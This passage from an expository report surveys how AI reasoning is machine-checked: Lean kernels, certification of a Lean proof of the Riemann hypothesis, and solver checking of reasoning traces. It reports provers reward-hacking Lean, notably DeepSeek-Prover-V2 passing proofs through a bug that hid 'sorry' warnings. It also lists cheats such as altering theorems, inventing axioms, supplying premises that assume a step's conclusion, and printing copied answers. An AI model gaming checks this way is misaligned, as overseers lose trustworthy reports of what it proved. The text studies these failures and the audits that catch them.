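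Since October 2026, Lean has included both of these kernels, along with nanoda and lean4lean. A single command checks a project with all four and with the official kernel. For this check, the official kernel uses a special memory allocator so that corrupted memory stops the program instead of silently changing the answer. De Moura asks users to tell the developers if the kernels disagree. His main worry now is size. One existing Lean project has more than 50 million lines, some users are proposing libraries of over a billion, and he says the present way of running external kernels can't keep up with projects that large.

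### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had a serious test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part 1/2.

The machine checks took only hours, though nobody could review 17 million lines in a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded each check as it finished. The library's 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definitions the statement relies on.

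The proof took up about 62 gigabytes when exported for outside checkers. Nanoda accepted it after nearly 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche checked almost 1.5 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) and accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean accepted all the compiled files, but five of them reached its default step limit, which Sutherland had to raise before running them again.

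The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it used a data type that those versions did not support. A newer con-leche could handle the type. This is consistent with the theorem about con-leche, which guarantees only that the program accepts nothing false, not that it accepts everything true.

The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. By then the exported file had also passed the official kernel, con-ron, and several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming languages. The checks ran on a plain data file, so any hostile program in the library could not have interfered with them.

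A kernel bug is unlikely to have produced this result. The proof would have had to exploit separate bugs in programs by different authors, and two of these programs come with proofs that leave little room for such bugs. Claude wrote much of con-leche, but no one has to take the program on trust, because its proof of correctness can be checked like any other.

### Provers that train against the checker

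In the Collatz case and at Trail of Bits, people were examining Lean's weaknesses. A prover, a model trained to write formal proofs, can come across a weakness even when nobody is looking for one. In training, the model earns a reward whenever a test program reports that Lean has accepted its proof, so if a faulty proof passes, the model becomes more likely to write others like it. This is called reward hacking, and it requires no intention to deceive.

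The best-documented case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025. Lean has a tactic that searches for a theorem to finish a proof. If the tactic leaves a gap, Lean should display its "sorry" warning. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 could suppress this warning, so that Lean reported success although no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. They trace at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs to this bug, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two, from the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. DeepSeek's own report had described the pattern.

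The kernel never accepted a false proof here. In a May 2025 message in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute argued that DeepSeek had placed too much trust in Lean's front end, the software between the user and the kernel. If the front end drops a theorem, the kernel will correctly report no errors in what is left. Rute proposed that the test should list the axioms and compare the theorems before and after the proof attempt.

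Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much difference such an audit makes. They ran the smaller DeepSeek prover on 659 PutnamBench problems, using a version of Lean that still had the bug. They compared independent attempts at each problem with a search procedure that split the problem into subgoals and made more attempts at the promising ones. They first counted a problem as solved if a proof compiled and did not contain the word "sorry". They then printed the axioms of every successful proof and removed those that depended on sorryAx, the axiom behind "sorry".

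| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Without the audit, making four times as many independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but it actually solved only one more. Guided search was still better after the audit, although 19 of its 44 apparent solutions at the larger budget were not proofs. A search that favours whatever compiles will turn up more of the trick if the model already uses it, and Bodla and Yang do not blame the search for creating it. The figures come from a single run and the counts are small, but the audit takes only one extra command per proof, so there is little reason to skip it.

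Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Bodla and Yang's results suggest that this does not always happen. They applied the same audit to two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and found no successful proof that depended on sorryAx in any of four benchmarks. The DeepSeek model also produced no such proofs on two sets of physics problems. Bodla and Yang suspect that it had not learned enough formal physics to write the surrounding code that the trick needs.

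Newer developers build defences into training. The Chinese company Meituan did so for a 560-billion-parameter model that it describes in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026). The team lists several kinds of cheating:

- changing the theorem so that the proof establishes something else
- failing to match the conditions that the problem set
- inventing axioms
- setting up a special context in which the code compiles

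Their test converts the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure, and rejects the proof if the trees do not agree.

Comparing syntax catches the simpler of these tricks with little computation, which matters when training involves huge numbers of proofs. But Lean users can define new notation, so the same text may mean one thing in the problem file and another in the proof. Comparator avoids this by comparing the statements after Lean has translated them into its core language. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator but say it does not address the DeepSeek bug. This seems too pessimistic, since according to the manual, Comparator checks the exported proof for the required theorem and so would detect its absence.

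Problem files can also let an invalid proof pass. Benchmark authors commonly write "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean then treats the statement as established, so a prover may be able to solve the problem by citing the problem itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword "proof_wanted", which records a statement without making it available to later proofs. They also advise against writing problems as axioms. Their automatic checks flagged 199 unsound uses of axioms or "sorry" in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from DeepSeek.

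Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. The DeepSeek case contradicts him if "bugs in Lean" includes the front end, but not if he meant the kernel, or an agent that looks for a bug to avoid the work of a proof, because the DeepSeek prover only repeated a pattern of code that its tests had accepted. Either way, his remark is limited reassurance. Models found several kernel bugs in 2026 when people asked them to, and someone who looked only at the check marks might not notice a successful exploit.

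### Four questions for a Lean proof

After OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed on his blog, Xena, four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem. The Lean community used these questions to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Question | What people did for the Riemann hypothesis | What Comparator does |
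|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Used Mathlib's statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | Nothing, because the user supplies the statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof | Compiles it in isolation |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and compared it with the theorem using two independent tools | Compares the theorem with the user's statement |
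| Is the proof valid? | Ran the exported proof through the official kernel and several others | Checks the axioms and runs one or more kernels |

The first question, before running the checker, is whether the code states the paper's main result. Buzzard counted about 38 of OpenAI's theorems for which the Lean code does not, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In one of these papers, which claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw the paper alongside a successful check could easily assume that the check covered the main theorem.

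Large proofs are hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a Lean file can run programs and AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

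Someone writing their own proof does not need all of this. According to Lean's manual, the editor's check marks are enough for everyday work with honest collaborators. The manual also describes two checks that are stricter than the check marks but less strict than Comparator. One is to list the axioms a proof uses. The other is to run a tool that replays the compiled files through the kernel, which catches programs that added a theorem to Lean's records without checking it.

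Lean's *Comparator* compiles a submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data. The comparison with the user's trusted "challenge" file and the kernel's check both happen outside the sandbox, where hostile code can't reach them. The installation instructions list nanoda, a second kernel, as optional. It looks essential after the summer's bugs, because two of them could get past Comparator if it ran only the official kernel. The public web version has used nanoda by default since August 2026.

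Even then, the user has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox is secure, that Comparator has no serious bug, and that the kernels it runs do not all fail on the same proof. The work on con-leche has already made some of these assumptions safer. The manual's remaining assumption is that the challenge file contains no human error. To check that, a person has to read the statement and any definitions it uses.

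## Valid steps in ordinary language: checking with a logic solver

Few reasoning traces outside mathematics would become Lean proofs. A trace might apply a benefits rule to a family, or draw a conclusion from a few medical abstracts, and nobody has written a library of theorems about either. Researchers usually check such traces with a solver, which needs no written proof but does need the premises and conclusion of each step in a formal language. In the systems below, a language model translates them, which researchers call autoformalization, and a model also supplies premises that the trace left out. The value of a successful check depends mainly on the quality of the translation and the added premises.

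### How VeriCoT checks a trace

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a checker of this kind. It takes a trace, split into steps, along with the question and any source document. It keeps a list of accepted statements, which starts out empty, and goes through the steps in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If the formal vocabulary lacks a word that the step needs, the model can add one and try again, up to three times. If that fails, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
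2. The solver Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the accepted statements. If so, VeriCoT marks the step "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the accepted statements. If so, the step passes.
4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts them, the model proposes premises that would support it, taken from the question, the document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the accepted statements, and Z3 tests again with the rest. If the formula still doesn't follow, VeriCoT marks the step "ungrounded".
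5. As an option, a language model judges the new premises. For a premise from the document, it decides whether the text supports it. For a common-sense premise, it decides whether the premise is acceptable in context.

A trace passes only if all its steps do. Z3 uses refutation, explained earlier, to test whether a step follows. This works for statements about numbers as well as for plain "if" and "not". According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), solvers of this type usually combine a search over assignments of true and false with a second component for a particular subject, such as linear arithmetic.

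In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document says that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the trace | Does it follow already? | Premise the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | No, the list is empty | The same statement, from the question |
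| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | No | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth (common sense) |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | No | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies (document) |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | Yes | None |

For the second step, Z3 searches for an age that is greater than 18 but no greater than 2023 − 2005, which is 18. No such age exists, so the step is valid given the premise. The third step's rule is narrower than the document's and follows from it, because everyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21.

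Suppose a step in the trace had been the false claim that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction, but it would not with the premise in the table, which sets only an upper limit of 18. If Charlie were 14, both the premise and the step would be true, so Z3 would find no conflict. If he were 17, the premise would be true and the step false, so the step doesn't follow from the premise either. VeriCoT would then prompt the model for more premises, and would mark the step "ungrounded" if it still didn't follow.

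The list also needs a lower limit to produce a contradiction: a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one. Charlie must then be 17 or 18, which rules out "at most 15". Most readers apply the lower limit without noticing, but Z3 uses only what is on the list.

### What VeriCoT's approval was worth

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 Anthropic model far weaker than current ones, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of artificial puzzles with rules such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit". BioASQ contains biomedical questions to be answered from research abstracts, and SARA is about US tax law.

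| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers, all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, traces that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers, traces that failed | about 61% | about 80% | about 79% |

The last row follows from the others. On ProofWriter, 45.2% of traces passed the check. Of these, about 6% had wrong answers and 94.1% had right ones, which is 42.5% of all traces. Since 75.8% of all traces had right answers, 33.3% of the total had right answers but failed the check. Failed traces made up 54.8% of the total, so about 61% of them had right answers.

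On ProofWriter, approval cut the rate of wrong answers from 24% to 6%, so it was informative there. The evidence from the other two sets is much weaker. On BioASQ, traces that passed were right only about four percentage points more often than traces that failed. Only about 86 of the 340 traces passed, so chance could easily explain the gap. The gap on SARA is about eight points, but only about 56 traces were approved, so chance could explain it too. ProofWriter is the easiest of the three to formalize, because its puzzles state their rules in a few fixed sentence patterns.

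A trace can be rejected even when its answer is right. One of the rejected ProofWriter traces correctly derived from the rules whether the mouse visits the rabbit, but remarked along the way that the mouse eats the tiger and that nothing else eats anything. VeriCoT marked this step "ungrounded". The remark was in fact false, since the puzzle says that the rabbit eats the dog, but Z3 found no contradiction because that sentence was not on the list. VeriCoT was right to reject the step, but the argument did not need the remark, so the error was no evidence against the answer.

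Feng and colleagues also sent the error reports back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. More traces then passed on all three datasets. On ProofWriter, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of those with right answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%, so traces that passed with a wrong answer rose from 2.7% to about 6% of the total. Overall accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter but rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA.

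A revised trace can pass without resolving the problem that made it fail. One BioASQ question is whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The first trace ended with the conclusion that large therapeutic molecules pass through them. This contradicted the listed premises that anything passing through weighs at most 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and that large therapeutic molecules weigh more. The revised trace instead started from one type of channel, Cx43, which lets large molecules through according to the source, and added that Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel.

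The revised trace passed even though its formulas imply that a large molecule in a Cx43 channel would weigh both more than 1,000 daltons and at most 1,000. Z3 reports a contradiction only if the formulas cannot all be true together, and these can all be true if there are no large molecules. No formula in the revised trace states that any exist.

The approvals were somewhat useful for choosing training data. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 51.1% on ProofWriter after training on traces that VeriCoT had approved, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly picked traces. However, its own traces passed slightly less often (23.2% compared with 24.6%).

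### Checking each step before the next

VeriCoT waits for a complete trace, by which time an early mistake may have affected everything after it. LogicTrack, the system by Hu and colleagues that splits each step into premises, background assumptions and a conclusion, checks a step before the model writes the next one. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, translates the step for Z3, and LogicTrack gives it a score:

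score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if three conditions hold, and otherwise 0:

- the premises come from the problem, not from the claim that the model has to decide
- the background assumptions are acceptable
- the formulas are consistent with one another

GPT-4o-mini is also the judge here. A step's verification score is 1 if Z3 shows that the conclusion follows, and 0 if Z3 refutes the conclusion or if repeated attempts produce no usable translation. Undecided steps get a fixed score between 0 and 1.

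LogicTrack keeps a step if its score is at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. If λ is 0.5, a step that gets 0 on either part scores at most 0.5, so it fails however well it does on the other part. When a step fails, LogicTrack discards it, tells the model briefly what went wrong, and has it continue from the last accepted step. But after two failed rewrites, LogicTrack keeps the attempt with the highest score and moves on, so a finished trace can contain steps that never passed.

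Hu and colleagues tested seven models, most of them small, on eight benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini gained most, with its average accuracy rising from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of problems for which it produced both a right answer and a fully verified trace rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. On ProofWriter, its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. The other six models gained between 0.2 and 4.3 points in average accuracy.

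More steps verified in most cases, as we would expect when a system rewrites the steps that fail. Accuracy did not always follow.

| Model and benchmark | Unverified steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA (logical reading comprehension) | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini on QASC (science questions) | 42.6% → 23.3% | 93.2% → 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on QASC | 44.7% → 16.3% | 84.9% → 75.3% |
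| Llama 3.1 8B on FOLIO (logic problems written by people) | 41.9% → 17.5% | 48.3% → 45.7% |

These test sets are small. The percentages are consistent with 176 questions for LogiQA and 73 for QASC, so the largest losses are 13 and 7 correct answers, and some of that may be chance. Still, a large drop in unverified steps did not improve the answers in these cases. One possible reason is that LogicTrack favours steps that GPT-4o-mini can translate and Z3 can prove. If a question depends on what a passage implies, the key step may be hard to formalize, and the model may replace it with an easier one that leads to a different answer.

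It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the solver. Hu and colleagues ran LogicTrack on SARA using each half of the score alone. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0% with fidelity alone, and to 73.2% with either verification alone or both. For Llama 3.1 8B, fidelity alone gave the best accuracy of the three. So fidelity, which is based mostly on a model's judgement, improved the answers about as much as Z3 did. The comparison includes no version that rewrote steps at random, so part of the gain may come from giving the model another try.

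Hu and colleagues also trained models on about 6,000 traces from LogicTrack. Many of these contained a rejected step, a special marker for backtracking, and the corrected step, so that a model could learn to correct its own mistakes without a solver. Training raised the Llama model's average accuracy from 55.1% to 68.1%, but the share of its steps that failed verification also rose slightly, from 42% to about 43%. Evidently, either accuracy or the share of verified steps can improve without the other.

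### The problem of supplied premises

Few reasoning traces pass VeriCoT's check if the model is not allowed to supply premises. When Feng and colleagues imposed this restriction, the share that passed fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 2.9% on BioASQ, and from 15.2% to 0.6% on SARA. Many of the supplied premises only restate the question or the document, so a reader can compare them with that text, but there is no such text for common-sense premises.

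A model can make any step valid by adding a premise, as long as the step doesn't contradict what came before. Let K be the accepted statements and F a step that neither follows from K nor contradicts it. If the model adds F itself as a premise, it passes VeriCoT's test for new premises because it is consistent with K, and the step then trivially follows from K and F. For example, "Charlie is at most 15" would pass if the model supplied "Charlie is 15" and nobody objected.

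A rule against copying the step would not be enough, because the model could supply "if K, then F" instead. Legitimate missing premises often have this form. The true premise "if Juan is a bachelor, he is not married" has the same form as the false one "if Charlie was born in 2005, he is at most 15 in 2023". By definition, any premise that closes the gap between K and F implies "if K, then F", so logic alone cannot separate a good premise from one that merely assumes the conclusion. The difference is whether anyone has a reason to believe the premise apart from wanting the conclusion.

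One of Feng and colleagues' examples is such a case. A SARA question asks whether a section of the tax code applies to Alice, who paid Bob for agricultural labour. One step of the trace says that the section's basic scope covers all agricultural labour. VeriCoT passed this step after the model supplied, as common sense, the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. In the formal version, this premise is identical to the main part of the step. The premise had some basis, since the reference text says that the section "applies to agricultural labor". But whether a tax rule has exceptions is a question of law that common sense cannot settle.

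In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) use supplied assumptions in training. They have a model write out what each step leaves unstated, because a prover would otherwise treat "dad" and "father" as unrelated words. The proof assistant Isabelle then checks the step. If it fails, the model uses the error message to revise the assumptions, and this repeats until the step passes or the attempts run out.

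In the paper's example, the premise is that a man gives a speech at a costume party, and the conclusion is that a man is public speaking. The step failed with the model's first assumption, that someone who gives a speech is speaking, but passed with its revised one, that a man who gives a speech is public speaking. The revised assumption restates the step as a rule. It is reasonable, but the procedure would also have accepted a false assumption that made the proof work.

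The score that Xu and colleagues use to select training data doesn't fully guard against this. Half of it depends on whether the final answer is right. The other half averages two numbers for each step. The first measures how similar the step's cited premises are in meaning to the given ones. The second is 1 if Isabelle proves the step and 0 otherwise, but if the translation has a syntax error, it is the model's average confidence in the words it wrote. A translation with a syntax error can therefore score higher than an accurate translation of an invalid step. No part of the score directly tests whether an added assumption is true.

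After this training, the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 62.8% to 89.0% on FOLIO but fell from 67.9% to 63.2% on LogiQA. Hu and colleagues tested the Llama model that Xu and colleagues had released and reported an average of 43.4%, lower than Llama without the training. That comparison is doubtful because the model scored 1.6% on one benchmark with three possible answers, far below guessing, which suggests that its answers were not in the required format.

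#### Who judges the premises

The remaining safeguard is a model that judges the premises. In VeriCoT, it rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable on SARA, 93% on BioASQ and 91% on ProofWriter. The rate was lowest on SARA, which covers tax law, where a wrong premise could cost someone money. A model also wrote the premises, and the judge sees the step that each one is meant to support. When Feng and colleagues added the judge's objections to the error reports used for revision, the results hardly changed.

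A solver could give the judge some help by testing whether a common-sense premise entails the step without the accepted statements. The SARA premise would fail this test because it entails the main part of its step by itself. The rule about ages would pass because it entails nothing about Charlie without his year of birth. But a premise of the form "if K, then F" would also pass.

LogicTrack tries to limit the assumptions themselves. Its prompt allows only links between words, such as synonyms and definitions, and includes the instruction "Never use Assumptions to fill logical gaps." GPT-4o-mini again judges whether a model obeys.

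Other work addresses related problems. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) rewards a step only if it is valid, consistent with the earlier steps and not already implied by them, so padding a trace with trivial steps earns no reward. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, this improved accuracy by up to 15.4 points over rewarding answers alone. These puzzles state their own rules, so a model has little need to add any. For ordinary text, *Rubric as Reward* more openly separates the validity of steps, which it considers machine-verifiable, from the use of premises, which it considers a matter of judgement.

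Checking with a solver can still save a person work. VeriCoT lists its premises in plain language and labels each with its source, so a reader can concentrate on a short list instead of the whole trace. An organisation that applies the same rules to thousands of people could also have experts approve one formal version of the rules in advance. The model would then have less freedom to add premises that suit its conclusion, though it would still have to translate the facts of each case.

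### How much depends on the translator

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to work with Z3. A model writes a complete program for the solver, runs it, reads the result, corrects the program if necessary, and then gives an answer. To guard against contradictory premises, the method treats a claim as proved only if the premises are consistent on their own.

To produce the training data, a teacher model attempted each problem several times. Ganguly and colleagues kept the attempts that reached the right answer with a program that ran, was not trivial and used the content of the question. They used failed attempts, and correct ones with weaker programs, as examples of what to avoid.

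The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 85.6% to 97.0% across 37 benchmarks. The error rate of its Z3 calls fell from 41.3% to 19.0%. On ProofWriter, the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 7.4% to 92.6%. Z3 itself did not change, so the improvement came entirely from how the model used it.

Better answers don't show that the programs represent the questions correctly, though. Ganguly and colleagues trained another version without requiring that programs be non-trivial and use the question's content. Its accuracy on five hard benchmarks was 58.3%, compared with 58.5% for the version trained with those requirements. Perhaps most programs would have met the requirements anyway, or a model can often reach the right answer with a program that represents the question badly.

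Some of the 37 benchmarks also test general or medical knowledge. When a question does not include the fact that determines its answer, the model has to write that fact into the program, and Z3's output only repeats what the model wrote. Ganguly and colleagues accept that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves meaning. Most tasks have no correct formal version for comparison, and no program can decide in every case whether two formulas of first-order logic are equivalent.

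It is also unclear whether the solver or the model solves the problem. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to turn a problem into a program and let the program find the solution. The problems involved scheduling, planning a day of meetings, logic puzzles and stacking blocks. They collected 2,000 attempts and used another model to label the traces. Its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

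In 85% of the traces, the model worked on the solution before writing the program, and this took up 24% of the reasoning. Most programs then computed the answer from scratch, so the earlier work was wasted. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, used something from the answer in the trace. Of these, 47 just printed an answer. The answer was correct in 26 of them, and all 26 passed because a test of a program's output can't detect whether the program computed the answer.

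Printing the answer from the trace does harm when that answer is wrong. None of the 19 programs that printed a wrong answer was correct, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently found the right answer. The samples are small, and 40 of the 47 printing programs came from one model on one task. The programs were also written in ordinary Python, without a logic solver.

The 84 independent programs are more relevant to solvers, because 37 of them reached the same wrong answer as the trace without copying it. The most likely explanation is that the model misread the problem and built the same misreading into both the trace and the program. A solver would then confirm the error, and the agreement between the two would look like independent support.

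To stop models from solving problems in the trace, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and distances in a problem with placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving without reducing accuracy, while warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter. However, placeholders do not prevent misreadings, and they work only when a problem's values can be cleanly separated from its structure.

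The same idea could apply to supplied premises. VeriCoT shows the model a step and asks for premises that support it, which encourages the model to tailor the premises to the step. Writing the premises before seeing the step would prevent this, but the model would then have to guess which of many everyday facts the step would need.

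## Valid steps in mathematics: checking with Lean, types and executable code

Mathematical traces are easier to formalize than traces about tax law, because equations already have exact meanings and Lean's library supplies most of the background facts. A model still has to turn each sentence into something a machine can check. It can write each step as a Lean theorem, assign types to the quantities and test whether they are compatible, or turn the calculations into code and run it. Stricter checks can usually handle fewer steps.

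### Proving each step in Lean

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a finished solution step by step. A language model splits the solution into steps, and GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem for each one, with the step's starting point as premises and its claim as the conclusion. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove each theorem.

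In one of their examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the trace concludes that it originally cost $36. With shorter names, the theorem is:

```
theorem price (s p : ℝ)
    (h₀ : s = 14.40) (h₁ : s = 0.4 * p) : p = 36
```

Here s is the sale price and p the original price. The prover substitutes 14.40 for s and solves the equation, and Lean accepts the proof. Lean does not check that "60% off" means 0.4 times the original price. If the trace and GPT-4o had both used "60% of" instead, h₁ would be s = 0.6 * p, and Lean would accept a proof that p = 24.

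Lean can also check claims that go beyond arithmetic. Another trace includes the claim that |x + 4||x − 1| + |x + 4||x + 5| equals zero if and only if x + 4 = 0. This is true because x − 1 and x + 5 cannot both be zero. The step omits that reason, so the prover had to fill the gap by going through the cases.

Safe records one of four results for each step:

- The step needs no check, for example because it only repeats something.
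- GPT-4o produced no valid Lean statement.
- The prover proved the statement.
- The prover failed to prove the statement.

### Unproved and refuted steps

If the trace had claimed that the shirt originally cost $24, and GPT-4o had translated the premises correctly, the theorem would be false. All 16 attempts would fail, and Safe would record a failed proof. But Safe would record the same result for a true theorem that was too hard for the prover, or for a correct step that GPT-4o had mistranslated.

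To refute a statement, a prover has to prove its negation. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this means finding values that make the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, the values s = 14.40 and p = 36 refute the claim that p = 24. The method can therefore end in a proof, a refutation or neither. The step checker in *HERMES* (2025) also has a separate result for inconclusive attempts. Safe never attempts refutations, so it cannot distinguish a false step from a true one that is hard to prove.

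A refutation applies only to the formal statement. If GPT-4o had left out h₁, the theorem would be that anything on sale for $14.40 originally cost $36. An original price of $50 would refute that, but the step in the trace would still be correct.

Lean often rejects steps that are mathematically correct. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write proofs with Lean code for every sentence, without seeing Lean's response. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to look for the first error in each of 99 proofs, without showing it their labels. Claude disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no mistake in 20 of the 47 that had failed. Another model had sorted the failures into mathematical errors and problems with the Lean code. Even in the two largest categories of mathematical error, Claude judged 13 of 30 failed steps to be sound. Claude may be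 wrong in some cases, but a gap this large suggests that a success in Lean is far more informative than a failure.

Disproofs are useful to systems that write proofs. The prover in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) breaks a theorem into smaller claims and tries to disprove claims as well as prove them. It disproved at least one of its claims on 292 of 672 PutnamBench problems and used the counterexamples to revise its plan. The instructions for the prover in *h1* (2026) allow a disproof only if the prover has real evidence, and describe "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy.

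### What FormalStep measures

Liu and colleagues also released FormalStep, a set of 30,809 Lean statements, each made from a single solution step. They had Llama 3.1 solve 500 competition problems, which produced 43,652 steps, and kept the 71% that GPT-4o translated into valid Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 25,017 of the statements, or 81%.

That 81% measures how well a prover handles small steps. It doesn't measure how many of the steps were right, because some of the statements come from mistaken solutions and nobody knows how many are provable. The statements may also differ from the steps they came from. GPT-4o-mini rated 80.9% of the statements as good matches. These figures imply that between 44% and 57% of all the steps had a statement that was both proved and rated a good match.

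### From step results to a score

Because its step results are so unreliable, Safe does not reject a trace for one failed proof. Instead, it feeds the sequence of results, without the text of the steps, to a very small neural network. Liu and colleagues trained this network on about 2,000 traces with known answers to estimate, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the final answer is right. Safe then multiplies this number, with a weighting, by the score from a process reward model, which does use the text. Lean is meant to check the steps already taken, while the reward model predicts whether they will lead to the right answer.

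The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for three of the four models tested. Each method except the first chose among five solutions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 49.1% | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 78.9% | 39.3% |
| Lean results alone | 55.1% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Process reward model alone | 58.1% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
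| Best pair of learned scorers | 59.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| Safe | 60.0% | 80.4% | 52.4% |
| At least one of the five is right | 70.8% | 87.8% | 62.6% |

The Lean results were informative, since for two of the models they beat a majority vote by a wide margin without using any of the text. But the reward model alone provided most of Safe's advantage over a single solution. For Llama 3.1, Safe's lead over a pair of learned scorers was 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500.

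The failed proofs are probably the weakest part. Of the steps the prover proved, 56.7% came from traces with right answers, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove. Lean guarantees each proof, but the final score is a statistical estimate.

### Traces as typed programs

Lean treats "if" as a function type, which is one case of the Curry–Howard correspondence between propositions and types, and between proofs and programs. Under this correspondence, a proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "p or q" is a proof of one of them, labeled to show which.

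*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies this idea to school arithmetic. GPT-5 writes its reasoning as a short program with labelled premises, operations and an answer. Every quantity has a type, such as "whole number", and a unit, such as dollars or a plain count. A checker then applies simple rules. For example, two quantities can be added only if they have the same unit, and nothing may be divided by dollars. The checker also confirms that a chain of permitted operations connects the premises to the answer.

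One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 scattered fruit. GPT-5's program computes 6 × 20 = 120 and then 120 + 67 = 187. All the quantities are counts, so both operations pass, and 187 is the right answer.

Suppose the second operation were 120 − 67 = 53. The type rules allow subtracting one count from another, the arithmetic is correct, and the answer still depends on the premises. The program is well-typed but wrong, because the problem calls for addition. Finer units would not catch the error, since both numbers are amounts of fruit.

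Lean would catch this mistake if the theorem stated the problem correctly, because in Lean the type is the whole claim. A program has the type "the total is 187" only if it proves that the total is 187. In Perrier's system the type is just "a count", which fits both 53 and 187. By the Curry–Howard correspondence, a program of that type proves only that a count exists.

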